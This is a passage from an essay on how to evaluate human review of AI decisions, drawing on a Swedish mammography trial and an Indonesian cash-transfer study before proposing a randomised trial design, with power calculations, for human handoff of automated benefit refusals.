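Experiments so far have addressed only parts of the problem. The Swedish breast-screening trial compared letting software choose who got a second reader with a fixed rule of two readers for every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the results ruled out the software raising the rate of cancers between screenings by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. But none of the women could trigger a second reading by asking. Alibaba's customer service experiment didn't randomise the triggers.

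*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) randomised who started the help. Some participants solving sliding-block puzzles had to press a button to get it, while others got it automatically after a period of inactivity whose length they had set themselves. But the help came from AI rather than a person, and failing a puzzle had no serious consequences.

The best model for the missing trial comes from an Indonesian cash-transfer programme. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic screening with a system in which households had to apply. According to J-PAL's *Improving Targeting of a Conditional Cash Transfer Program in Indonesia*, the researchers randomly assigned 400 villages to one method or the other. In half the villages where people had to apply, the registration site was further away.

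Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit where they had to apply for it, compared with 7% where officials screened them automatically. Richer households were less likely to receive it where they had to apply. Automatic screening began with a list of people who had received similar help before or who local officials thought might qualify, so it could miss families the officials didn't know about. But where households had to apply, 39% of the poorest didn't, and moving the application site 1.6 kilometres further away cut applications by 5.8 percentage points without making the applicants any poorer on average. Both methods used the same test of household assets to decide who qualified, so the experiment compared ways of starting a case and involved no handoff from software to human judgement.

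An operator that already uses a confidence threshold to hand off cases can estimate how handoff affects accuracy without running a trial. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) proposes comparing cases just below and just above the threshold. These cases are nearly identical, but those below go to a human and those above stay with the model, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of the handoff. The estimate holds only near the threshold, so it can't show how a human would have handled the model's confident errors far above it.

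A decisive trial would take people whom an AI system is about to refuse and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

| Group | What happens before the refusal takes effect |
|---|---|
| Request | The person gets a notice and can ask for a human |
| Model | The same, and the least certain refusals go to a reviewer |
| Rule | The same, and every refusal goes to a reviewer |
| Rule with invitation | The same as the rule, and the office first asks each person for missing facts |

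Every group keeps the right to ask for a human, because a trial can't take away a legal right. Each group also needs its own reviewers, since in a shared queue the thousands of cases from the rule would delay everyone who had asked. Where separate reviewers aren't practical, the researchers could randomise whole offices, as the Indonesian team did with villages. A second version of the trial should give every group the same number of reviewer hours, to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of extra reviewer time.

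The main outcome should be the number of wrong decisions remaining, whether they favor the person or go against them. To measure it, auditors would check a random sample from each group, including cases that no trigger picked out. The auditors would not know which group each case came from, and they would contact the people concerned to find missing facts. The researchers should also record how long people waited, whether they went without the benefit meanwhile, how much time reviewers spent, and whether the remaining errors fell more heavily on disabled people or others with a reason not to ask.

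Follow-up has to be long enough because early differences can shrink. In a randomised test of a customer support agent, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found that the share of customers who came back was 5.2 percentage points lower with the new agent after 48 hours, but only 2.9 points lower after five days. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent even though fewer customers returned, so neither measure can replace the other. Reviewers may also change their habits as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses this problem in experimental design.

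The trial wouldn't have to be very large. In the example, 15.3% of the people the system was going to refuse remain wrongly refused under the model's trigger, and 12% under the rule. The researchers would need to audit about 1,700 of these people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they sampled from all 10,000 decisions instead, they would need about 9,600 per group, because most of the audited decisions would be approvals that nobody disputes.
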